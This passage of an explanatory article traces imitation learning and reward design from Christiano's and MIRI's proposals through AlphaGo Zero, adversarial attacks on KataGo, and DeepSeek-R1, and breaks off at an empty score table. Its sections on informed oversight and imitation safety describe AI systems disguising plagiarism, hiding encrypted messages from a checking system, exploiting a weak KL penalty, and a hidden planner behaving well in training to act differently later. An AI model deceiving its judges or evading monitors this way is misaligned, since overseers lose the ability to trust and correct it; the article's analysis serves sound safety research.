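Some objections to copying people turned out to be less serious than they seemed. A person is never in the machine's situation, but can operate the machine by remote control, which produces recordings in the right format. The person may also be bad at the task, as most people would be at steering every joint of a robot arm. A second AI can then handle the basic motions, and the new system learns to copy the combined behavior of the person and the second AI.

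In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, also on Arbital, Christiano used the same idea to answer researchers who had dismissed copying because it seemed to stop at human level. If the demonstrators use AI, a copy of their work could go far beyond what a person can do unaided. He wrote that how far it could go was "a big open question". The idea later grew into iterated amplification, a method for supervising strong systems with the help of weaker ones.

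### The robot that always fails

His main objection was that most machines can't copy a person exactly, and the closest copy they can manage may be useless. Suppose a person tries to stack blocks in about three seconds, succeeds 95% of the time, and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

| | Quick success | Slow success | Collapse |
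|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Robot that does the job | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Robot that always fails | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The robot that does the job never does what the person does. The one that always fails matches the person in 5% of trials, which is the best this robot can achieve. A common measure of the difference between two policies, the *KL divergence*, gives the same ranking. For a robot with probabilities $r$ and a person with probabilities $h$, it is

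$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,h) = \sum_a r(a)\log_2\frac{r(a)}{h(a)}.$$

This divergence is the average evidence per trial, in bits, that the robot's behaviour didn't come from the person. A robot that always fails has a divergence of $\log_2(1/0.05) \approx 4.3$ bits. A single slow success would prove that the behaviour came from the robot, so any policy that includes slow successes has an infinite divergence.

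Christiano adds that always failing also makes the robot hardest to tell from the person, which slightly overstates the problem. A judge who sees one trial and knows how both behave will be right 97.5% of the time, whether the robot always fails or stacks the blocks slowly in 95% of trials and fails in the other 5%. The tie is still a problem, because stacking the blocks doesn't improve the robot's score on this measure.

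Everyone here wants the imitator to stack slowly and successfully, which the person never does. So an imitator that can't copy exactly isn't guaranteed to avoid what its user wouldn't do, and its user shouldn't want that guarantee anyway.

A program trained to imitate people can perform badly when they do something it can't learn to do. Suppose people playing a video game sometimes collect a star, and the program can't learn to. A second program, trained to tell people from machines, may learn the rule that any player who collects a star is human. The first program, trained to pass as human, then spends its time trying to collect stars and scores badly, even if it could have scored as well as a person by other means. As one way around this, Christiano suggested that the person stop collecting stars and look for a way to score well that the program can copy. He called this "meeting halfway".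 It is easy enough with stars, but in a harder task the demonstrator might need to understand the program's limits very well.

### Three sources of reward

Christiano's fallback was to maximise something again, such as a person's rating of each action. This leads to what he called the reward engineering problem, which is how to turn a judge's answers into a reward that the learner maximises by behaving well. The problem assumes that the learner's task is open-ended and has no score, and that the judge is smarter than the learner and can spend as long as necessary on each piece of work.

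The judge could rate the work. Or the judge could do the task too, and the reward could depend on how closely the learner's work resembles the judge's. A third possibility is to infer the judge's goal by inverse reinforcement learning and reward the learner for achieving it.

Rewarding an AI for resembling people brings back the problem of the robot that always fails, and it also requires a good way to measure resemblance. The best candidate at the time was the *generative adversarial network*, in which one network produces imitations and another, the distinguisher, is trained to tell them from human work. The imitator is rewarded when the distinguisher mistakes its output for human work. As Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues point out in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a distinguisher that can judge grammar but not content will only teach the imitator to write grammatically.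 In a 2016 talk, published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor of MIRI raised the open question of whether the distinguisher has to be smarter than the imitator, and if so by how much.

Inferring the goal is difficult when the demonstrations are uninformative. If a person always builds a tower quickly and perfectly, the recordings don't show whether a clumsier robot should give up height or stability. Taylor and colleagues also objected that the method treats people as if they were successfully pursuing a goal, when they are often "irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral". The reward function that the method produces must then rate the learner's work, so it can go wrong in the same ways as a human judge.

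### Why a smarter judge can miss plagiarism

A judge can be smarter than a learner and still fail to rate its work correctly. Taylor and colleagues gave the example of a system that learns to write novels, which a person rates for quality and originality. Even a system far less intelligent than the person could get away with plagiarism by rewording an existing novel enough to defeat a text search. The person would recognise the copy at once with both books side by side, but would first have to find the original among all the books ever published.

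The system has an advantage over the judge because it produced the novel. Its computation used the information about which book it copied, while the judge sees only the finished novel. Intelligence helps the judge search for the copied book, but doesn't reveal which book it was.

This matters for training because the reward depends on what the judge notices. Suppose an original novel by the system earns 5 points on average, while a disguised classic earns 9 if the judge misses the copying and 0 otherwise. If the judge catches a proportion $p$ of copies, copying pays whenever

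$$9(1-p) > 5, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \tfrac{4}{9}.$$

A judge who catches 40% of copies would therefore train the system to plagiarise. The judge would also think training was going well, because the average rating would rise from 5 to 5.4.

In a second example, one system draws pictures of cats and another checks that they contain no secret messages. Hiding a message is easy, but finding it is practically impossible, because the lowest-order digits of the pixel values should be random and a well-encrypted message looks random too. Without the key, the checking system can't tell which pictures contain messages, however intelligent it is. Taylor and colleagues admitted that this case was less plausible, but it shows that a clever enough judge won't always be sufficient.

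MIRI's agenda called this the problem of *informed oversight*. Christiano had suggested that the system produce a report with each piece of work. For a novel, the report could list the books the novel draws on, so that the judge would have only a few to check for plagiarism. But an honest list may lower the novel's rating, so the system needs a separate reward for a report that helps the judge, and the two rewards conflict. Nobody knew what a report should contain in general, either. A list of books would expose plagiarism but not a hidden message, and exposing another trick might require information that neither the designers nor the judge had thought to ask for.

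Another possibility is to look inside the system. If a program looks up a painting while it draws, a log of what it looked at will reveal the source, but no such log exists if it has memorised the painting in its weights. Taylor and colleagues thought research on making networks easier to understand was a good first step, but had not yet dealt with systems that can manipulate their supervisors.

### Choosing from the best human-like plans

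Taylor had also proposed a compromise between copying and maximising, the *quantilizer*. It starts from a distribution $D$ over possible plans, for example the probability that a person would choose each one. It ranks the plans by the score the designers specified, keeps the best fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks one of those plans at random in proportion to $D$. With $q = 1$, it imitates. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to plans a person might conceivably choose.

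Discarding the rest of the distribution makes each remaining plan more likely, by a factor of $1/q$. If $Q(a)$ is the probability that the quantilizer chooses plan $a$, then

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that plan $a$ does, which the score may ignore completely. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all the plans gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

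The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times what it would be if the system just imitated people. The designers don't have to know what the harm is.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, describes a system that has to make money on the stock market and whose score leaves out market crashes. Suppose that one in a million human-like trading plans causes a crash and that a crash costs a billion dollars. Imitation then has an expected harm of 1,000 dollars. With $q = 0.01$, the chance of a crash rises to at most one in 10,000, and the expected harm to at most 100,000 dollars. If the most profitable plan causes a crash, a maximiser will always choose it.

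The expected harm reaches the limit of 100,000 dollars if all the plans that cause crashes are among the most profitable 1%. If they are spread evenly over the ranking, it stays at 1,000 dollars. Suppose the plans' profits follow a bell curve. The best 10% are on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best 1% about 2.7. Going from $q = 0.1$ to $q = 0.01$ therefore raises the limit on expected harm tenfold, but the gain by only about half.

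Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher expected score for the same guarantee. If no plan may become more than 100 times as likely as it is under $D$, the way to get the highest expected score is to start with the best plans and make each one 100 times as likely until the probabilities add up to 1, which happens after exactly 1% of the distribution.

The guarantee gets much weaker when a system makes many choices in a row. Suppose a disaster takes three steps, and a person would take each with a probability of one in 1,000, independently of the others. A person would cause the disaster once in a billion tries. A system that quantilizes each step separately with $q = 0.01$ may take each with a probability of one in ten, and so cause the disaster once in 1,000 tries, a million times as often. MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The guarantee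 is also useful only if $D$ is already quite safe, because quantilizing with this $q$ can multiply the risk of even a single choice by 100.

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines another condition that the guarantee needs, a limit on how much unmeasured good a plan can do. Imagine that half of all human plans do 1,000 units of good that the score ignores, and the other half do 1,000 units of harm. These average to zero, so human behaviour looks harmless. But if the harmful half has the higher scores, the quantilizer picks only from that half. Without a limit on the unmeasured good, the loss is also unlimited, and Carey proved that only plain imitation then keeps a guarantee.

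He also tested the method on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately poor score. In one, a one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward when the real aim was to hop as far and as long as possible. Reinforcement learning got high scores but poor real results on all three tasks, and the quantilizers got better real results on each. Quantilizers beat imitation only on the hopping task, where a network trained on the best 1% of 3,835 demonstrations (about 38) clearly beat one trained on all of them. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only one of the three where the theory offered a guarantee. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines" on these tasks is therefore true of reinforcement learning but not consistently true of imitation.

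### MIRI's agenda and the original scalable oversight

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, MIRI's 2016 agenda, lists quantilizers under "mild optimization", one of eight research topics. Another is "robust human imitation", which means getting a system to do what a trusted person would have done after some time to think. Taylor and colleagues wanted a measure of success that always improves as the imitation gets better, and some statistical guarantee that the system will eventually give good answers. Even this modest goal seemed dangerous to them, since a system might operate on the person's brain to find out what that person would have done. They also doubted that imitation would be practical for difficult work. To imitate an engineer designing a new jet engine, a system may need a detailed model of the engineer's mind, which could be harder to learn than engineering.

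The other influential agenda of that year, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", introduced the term *scalable oversight* for a more ordinary difficulty. Amodei and colleagues imagined an office-cleaning robot whose real aim was to please a user who spent a few hours inspecting the result. The user can judge the office, but if each inspection takes three hours and the robot needs 10,000 practice runs, inspecting every run would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. Training therefore has to rely mostly on a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot can exploit the difference between that check and the user's judgment.

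They proposed to study this as *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, in which the agent sees its reward for only a small share of its attempts but has to do well on all of them. The simplest method ignores the other attempts and learns very slowly. A better one uses the few rewards it sees to learn which easily obtained signals predict the reward. The robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a full inspection, and later that checking for visible dirt works almost as well. It would have a reason not to sweep dirt under the rug, because that would make the check less reliable.

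As a first experiment, they suggested showing an agent its reward on only a random 10% of attempts at a simple control task, to see whether it could learn nearly as fast as when it saw the reward every time. An agent might also learn an Atari game from the score displayed on the screen after seeing only a few real rewards. In both experiments, the right reward exists but is hidden from the agent most of the time.

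Informed oversight is a different problem. Taylor and colleagues noted that it remains even with unlimited feedback, because a complex system may deceive its judge. More inspections would help the office robot but wouldn't reveal an encrypted message in a picture of a cat. The term "scalable oversight" now covers both problems, including work that no unaided person can judge.

### Is a perfect imitator safe?

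All of this assumed that a good copy of a safe person would also be safe. David Krueger questioned this in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People make many decisions by planning, so a flexible network that learns to imitate their decisions will probably learn to plan too, but it won't learn exactly the same procedure. For instance, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, while the network may learn to plan without that limit. It would then have much more reason to acquire resources and protect itself.

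Krueger listed replies to his own argument, including that small errors in the imitation may be harmless, and said he was very uncertain how much the problem mattered. His example also has a weakness. A manager who looks only three months ahead will sometimes sell a machine that the company needs next year, and a planner without that limit wouldn't. If the training data include such decisions, training will correct the difference, so it survives only if the data contain few of them.

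Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defended imitation against Krueger's argument and five others. They start from the claim that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let humanity die out if they had. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, which training pushes against. In reply to Krueger, they say that a system clever enough to take over the world is clever enough to tell human planning from perfect planning. They add that a model that plans like a person in most situations and perfectly in a few special ones would be a needlessly complicated explanation of the data. This is a good answer to the argument as they present it, that imitators will *probably* learn a dangerous kind of planning, but Krueger had claimed only that imitators might.

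They also respond to the worry that a hidden planner might behave well in training so that it can act differently later. Some part of the network must work out what a person would do, and during training the planner only approves the result every time. "A rock could do that", they write, so further training should replace the planner with something simpler. They concede that this argument isn't conclusive and depends on how the network is built.

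Another objection to Cohen and Hutter's starting point is that nobody has had the chance to gain total control over humanity, so the record contains little evidence of what people would do with that much power. Researchers at LawZero, an AI safety organisation, warn in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that AIs with human-like drives and superhuman abilities could be dangerous. Cohen and Hutter can reply that an imitator wouldn't have those abilities. People don't know how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation of a person won't produce a workable plan for it. That is reassuring, but it also limits how useful the imitator can be. An earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), gives this limit as the reason to want an agent that could do significantly better than its human mentor, rather than an imitator.

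### Keeping an optimiser close to an imitator

Developers of language models usually want both, so they train a model to imitate human text and then train it further with reinforcement learning, penalizing its KL divergence from the imitator. Taylor's quantilizers have a similar aim. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ diverges from its starting distribution by $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found a flaw in this safeguard. Hutter and Russell are also among the authors, so two of the people who defend pure imitation are warning against relying on it as a restraint. Suppose there is an action that the people in the training data would never take. Measured against those people, an agent that takes it has an infinite divergence. But the agent's designers can only measure against the imitator, which has never seen the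 new situation and can't rule the action out. If the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million, an agent that always takes it has a divergence of only

$$\log_2 10^6 \approx 20 \text{ bits}.$$

The imitator alone would almost never do it, but the agent will if the reward outweighs the penalty. A quantilizer that uses a learned imitator in place of people has the same weakness, because its bound is relative to the imitator's mistakes.

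Cohen and colleagues proved a general version for an idealised imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data and favours short ones. "Behave like a person until something unprecedented happens, then maximise the reward" is a fairly short program, and it fits the data perfectly until that moment. The imitator must therefore give it some probability, however safe the demonstrators were. So once something unprecedented has happened, the agent can get close to the maximum reward while its total penalty stays within a limit that doesn't grow with how long it acts. More training data helps only very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

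Real networks are not ideal imitators of this kind, so Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They found that the trained model exploited the fact that the imitator does not readily rule out simple behaviour, and described the result as bad but not catastrophic. The experiment supports only part of the argument because it doesn't show that strategies that nearly maximise reward are simple in practice.

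Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure what the person would do, instead of spreading its probability over every action it can't rule out. They summarize it as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) had already given error bounds for such an imitator, even in a world that never resets after a mistake. The ideal version takes too much computation to run, and they had no way to test it in practice when they proposed it as a safeguard.

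## 2017 and after: board-game programs trained without human games

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to find out whether training on human games had helped or limited AlphaGo. The new program started from random play and used no human games. In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it had won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that defeated Lee.

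### Search as the teacher

AlphaGo Zero has a single network with weights $\theta$. For any position, it gives a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and a value $v$, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Training repeats this loop:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of a tree search much like AlphaGo's, but with this one network and without rollouts.
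2. The share of simulations that went through each move becomes a new probability $\pi_a$. The program draws its first 30 moves from these probabilities and afterwards plays the most visited move.
3. The rules decide the winner, which gives $z = 1$ or $z = -1$ for the player to move in each position.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict both $\pi$ and $z$.
5. If the new network wins more than 55% of 400 games against the best one so far, it replaces it and plays the next 25,000 games.

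The loss in step 4 is

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a value of 0.2. The search then uses 25%, 10% and 65% of its simulations on them, and the player loses the game, an outcome of -1. The first term is $(-1-0.2)^2 = 1.44$, and training to reduce it lowers the value. The second term is AlexNet's loss with the search's proportions in place of a single label. It is about 1.75 here, and would fall to its minimum of 0.86 if the network's probabilities matched the search's proportions. The third term, with $c = 0.0001$, penalises large weights to discourage memorisation.

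The second term makes this a kind of imitation learning, with the program's own search as the demonstrator. The search usually plays much better than the network alone, because it has looked ahead. Once the network has learned to suggest C immediately, the next search can spend its simulations on what happens after C. The Atari network that Guo and colleagues trained in 2014 had also copied a tree search, but their planner never used the network, so it never got any better. In AlphaGo Zero, each improvement in the network also improves its teacher. (Christiano later compared this loop to iterated amplification.)

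Silver and colleagues guarded against the narrow self-play that Tesauro had warned about by mixing random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of every search. The noise had a weight of one quarter and gave every move a chance of being tried. Training went smoothly, without the oscillations that earlier researchers had described.

### The same idea in Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed this method at University College London and called it *expert iteration*. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* applies it to Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their experiments separate the two halves of the loop.

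First they trained a network to copy an ordinary tree search. Without looking ahead, the network played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. Then they used the network to guide the search. The guided search won 97% of its games against the ordinary one, whereas doubling the number of simulations in the ordinary search gave a win rate of only 56%. A network trained on the guided search can therefore learn from much stronger play. As they repeated these steps, later networks comfortably beat the searches used to train earlier ones. Without the step that improves the search, one version of the method is the same as DAgger, an earlier imitation-learning algorithm.

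Anthony and colleagues also compared two training targets. They trained one network on only the move the search finally chose, and another on the share of visits the search gave each move, as in AlphaGo Zero. The two networks predicted the search's moves about equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are almost equally good, the search gives them similar shares of visits, so training on those shares penalizes the network only slightly for confusing them.

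The finished program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program with many hand-written rules, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. It won 59.3% when MoHex ran ten times as many. A newer and considerably stronger version of MoHex was not available, and the tests used a small 9 by 9 board, so the results do not show that it was the best Hex program of its time.

### Were the human games a help or a limit?

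The 100–0 score doesn't answer this, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues found that switching to residual layers added over 600 Elo points, and that combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more. They therefore trained a second network of the same design to predict moves in human games from KGS, and compared it with the one trained by self-play for three days:

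| | Human games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| Playing strength, with search | ahead at first | ahead within 24 hours |

(The article's text has the human-trained network predicting winners better, but its own figures show the opposite.)

The network that was worse at predicting human moves was therefore better at winning. It still chose the same move as the professionals about half the time, although it had not been trained on any of their games. A program that learned only from human games started ahead but fell behind in less than a day.

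After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours, the two programs played 100 games, with the same two hours of thinking time per player as in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's specialised chips and its opponent on 48.

AlphaGo Master started from human games and then improved by self-play, using the same training algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero. In January 2017 it won all 60 online games it played against top professionals. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11, so human games were unnecessary even to reach this level. It is less certain whether human games had held Master back, because Master also used rollouts and inputs that people had designed.

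The network learned much of what the search worked out. Without any look-ahead, the larger AlphaGo Zero network was rated 3,055, compared with 1,517 for the 2016 policy that imitated people and 2,908 for Fan Hui.

### What self-play rediscovered

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero tried greedily to capture stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its games showed that it could tell which groups of stones were safe and knew how to build influence and territory. It also found several *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that professionals learn. Because it learned without human examples, its play is independent evidence that these parts of Go theory are sound.

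After 47 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero's most frequent corner sequence was one that professionals also play, but it later came to prefer a previously unknown variation. It also learned in a different order from people. Beginners soon learn about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

In December 2017, DeepMind applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess and to shogi, the Japanese form of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They trained a separate network for each game and played 100 games against a leading program, with one minute per move:

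| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two. It trained on games generated by 5,000 chips in parallel, and one chip would have needed more than two years to generate as many as they did in four hours.

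Chess programs had been better than any person for about two decades, so AlphaZero's chess result is mainly a comparison between learned knowledge and the knowledge people had written into earlier programs. Grandmasters and programmers had refined Stockfish's formula for judging positions over many years. AlphaZero learned to judge positions well enough to beat Stockfish while examining 80,000 per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also found the 12 most popular human openings by itself and played them often in training.

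### How professionals changed their play

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used KataGo to judge 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021, considering only the first 60 moves of each game. They compared the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. If these were 52% and 55%, the move scored $100 - 3 = 97$.

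Scores changed little for 66 years and then rose clearly after 2016. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that led to a sequence not found in any earlier game. Before 2016, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards they scored only 0.09 points lower, because novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60. These gains are small for a single move, but they can add up over the 30 moves each player makes in the 60 studied per game.

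Players evidently learned something more general from the programs than individual moves to memorise. Scores rose even among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. They also rose between moves 21 and 50, where memorisation is impractical because 99% of games had departed from every earlier game by move 21.

It is harder to establish how much of this AlphaGo caused, because superhuman programs reached the whole profession within a couple of years and left no comparison group. KataGo may also be biased toward a style that players picked up from similar programs. Shin and colleagues leave open whether playing novel moves itself made people better.

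A later study suggests that part of the change began before AlphaGo. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the fates of different parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Players now leave more of these connected fights unresolved, almost as many as the program Leela Zero does. The increase started after 2008, when tree-search programs were improving, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then levelled off. More complex play isn't necessarily better, since random moves scored highest on this measure for most of the game. Players still make errors more often as unresolved fights accumulate.

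### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

A program that learns by self-play practises only against opponents much like itself, so it can be left with weaknesses that a different opponent would expose. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent, called an adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it leads KataGo into a blunder that a person would avoid. For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%.

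KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions like those in the lost games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One was to alternate between training the adversary and training the defender for nine rounds. The other was to replace KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, a different type of network. These are the win rates of adversaries trained against each version:

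| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo with special positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with special positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 72% comes from only 50 games, but even with 4,096 simulations KataGo is much stronger than the best professionals. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS, without help from a computer. He even won after giving it a head start of nine stones, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose.

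The defences work against attacks the program met in training. After the first defence, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that ran 32 simulations per move. Finding a new attack also took more computation, and some new attacks worked only against a limited search. One adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096. Still, the adversary that won 42% at 65,536 simulations took only about a quarter of the computation used to train the defender.

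Because the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, though they did not test this directly. Both copies of a program could overlook the same winning reply. The player who should have lost would then win, and training would raise the value of a losing position. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) provides some support from two small games for which researchers can calculate perfect play, though this is limited evidence about Go. Ordinary AlphaZero training could fail badly in these games because the network learned from the results of its own flawed play. AlphaGo was also unprepared for Lee's move 78, which suggests that starting from human games does not reliably prevent such weaknesses.

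KataGo is superhuman in ordinary games against professionals, but not against everyone who knows about this weakness. Elo ratings can't represent this because they assign each player a single number, and the results here form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

### What made Go favourable

AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, but it still had the exact rules, so its search could calculate the position after any move. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned to predict the effects of its moves instead, but it still needed a simulator to train in. Silver and colleagues also built into AlphaGo Zero the knowledge that the board is a grid and that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value.

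Simulating games was also fast. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games, which would take two people over 1,100 years of continuous play at two hours per game.

Under the rules people normally use in Go, the score is not well defined if a game stops before the borders between territories are settled. Silver and colleagues therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with a scoring rule that gives a definite winner for any final position.

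Go also has two opposed players, so a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, and one side can gain only if the other loses. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that self-play should reach superhuman level in such games, given enough computing power and a large enough network. But it also argues that when one program sets tasks and another solves them, a clever enough task-setter can collect its reward with tasks that teach the solver nothing useful, and progress stops.

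## 2020 to 2026: language models copy people first, then train on checkable results

Go's rules define every legal move and decide who has won, so a program can learn the game without human examples. No such rules exist for answering questions or writing reports, so language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) began as AlphaGo did, by copying people. Developers later added a training stage for mathematics and programming in which the model earns a reward when a program finds its answer correct.

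### Next-word prediction as imitation

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, it learns from an enormous amount of mostly human text. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

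Language model pretraining uses the same loss as AlexNet, but the model predicts the next token instead of an image's class. Nobody has to label the text, because its writer has already supplied the next token.

To produce text, the program picks a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it and predicts again. This makes the predictor a policy, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Steven Byrnes points out in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that this differs from how people learn. Pretraining turns the observation that the next letter is "a" directly into the behaviour of writing "a", whereas people who watch someone skateboard don't automatically start skateboarding, and are less likely to if they despise the skateboarder.

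In the second stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, the model trains with the same loss on a much smaller, curated set of questions and good answers. These are demonstrations in the ordinary sense. (Many developers then add reinforcement learning based on people's comparisons of answers.)

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) argues that solutions written by people often leave out the steps where the writer reflects on and checks the work. A worked solution in a textbook contains no wrong turns, so a model that copies it gets no examples of noticing a mistake and going back. Pomerleau's steering network lacked examples of recovery for the same reason.

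### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: a reward for the right answer

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, wanted to know whether a model could learn to reason without such demonstrations. It took its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, skipped fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning. The result was DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Training repeated these steps:

1. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, each consisting of some reasoning and a final result.
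2. A program scores every answer. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. A second reward of equal weight is for putting the reasoning and the result between the right markers. Nothing scores the reasoning itself.
3. Each answer's total reward $r_i$ is compared with the rewards of the other answers to the same question. This gives its *advantage*:

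$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable.

If all 16 answers follow the format, they get the same format reward, which cancels out. If four of them are correct, the remaining rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.43$. Each correct answer then has an advantage of $0.75/0.43\approx1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.43\approx-0.58$. If only one answer is correct, its advantage rises to 3.87, so a correct answer counts for more when it is rare.

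AlphaGo's self-play update worked in much the same way, with a value network supplying the expected result. Here the group's average supplies it, which removes the need to train a second network about as large as the model.

The full objective for a question $q$ with $G=16$ answers $o_i$ is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL},\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}.$$

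The ratio $\rho_i$ measures how much more probable an answer has become since the model wrote it. Once the ratio has moved far enough in the right direction, clipping removes the incentive to push it further. The KL term penalises distance from a reference copy of the model, with a weight $\beta$ of only 0.001. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 updates, so the penalty slowed the drift from human text more than it limited how far the model could drift in total.

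If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they get equal rewards and the model learns nothing from them. DQN had the same difficulty in Montezuma's Revenge. R1-Zero avoided it because pretraining had made the model good enough to occasionally get some hard questions right.

R1-Zero's share of correct answers on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American secondary school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million written answers. Taking the most common result from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. R1-Zero was superhuman only in the sense that it beat the average competitor, the human baseline in the paper. The comparison doesn't show how it ranked against the best students.

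During training, R1-Zero's answers also grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the model checked its work and changed its approach more often. At one point, it suddenly began using the word "wait" more frequently. The training rewarded only correct results and the required format, not length or reflection.

Despite its name, R1-Zero resembles the AlphaGo of 2016 more than AlphaGo Zero, because it also began with imitation. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek says some of the web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero therefore learned without worked solutions only in its last stage.

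### Why human-style examples came back

R1-Zero was hard to read. It sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one line of reasoning, and it was weak at general tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, by alternating between imitation and reward. The model first learned from thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style, then trained on checkable questions. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the next step, in which the model generated many answers and the best of them, mixed with other material, made about 800,000 examples for another round of fine-tuning. A final stage of reinforcement learning covered general requests as well.

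These are some of the scores, in percent:

| | R1-Zero | After the first examples | After the first reward stage | After more fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
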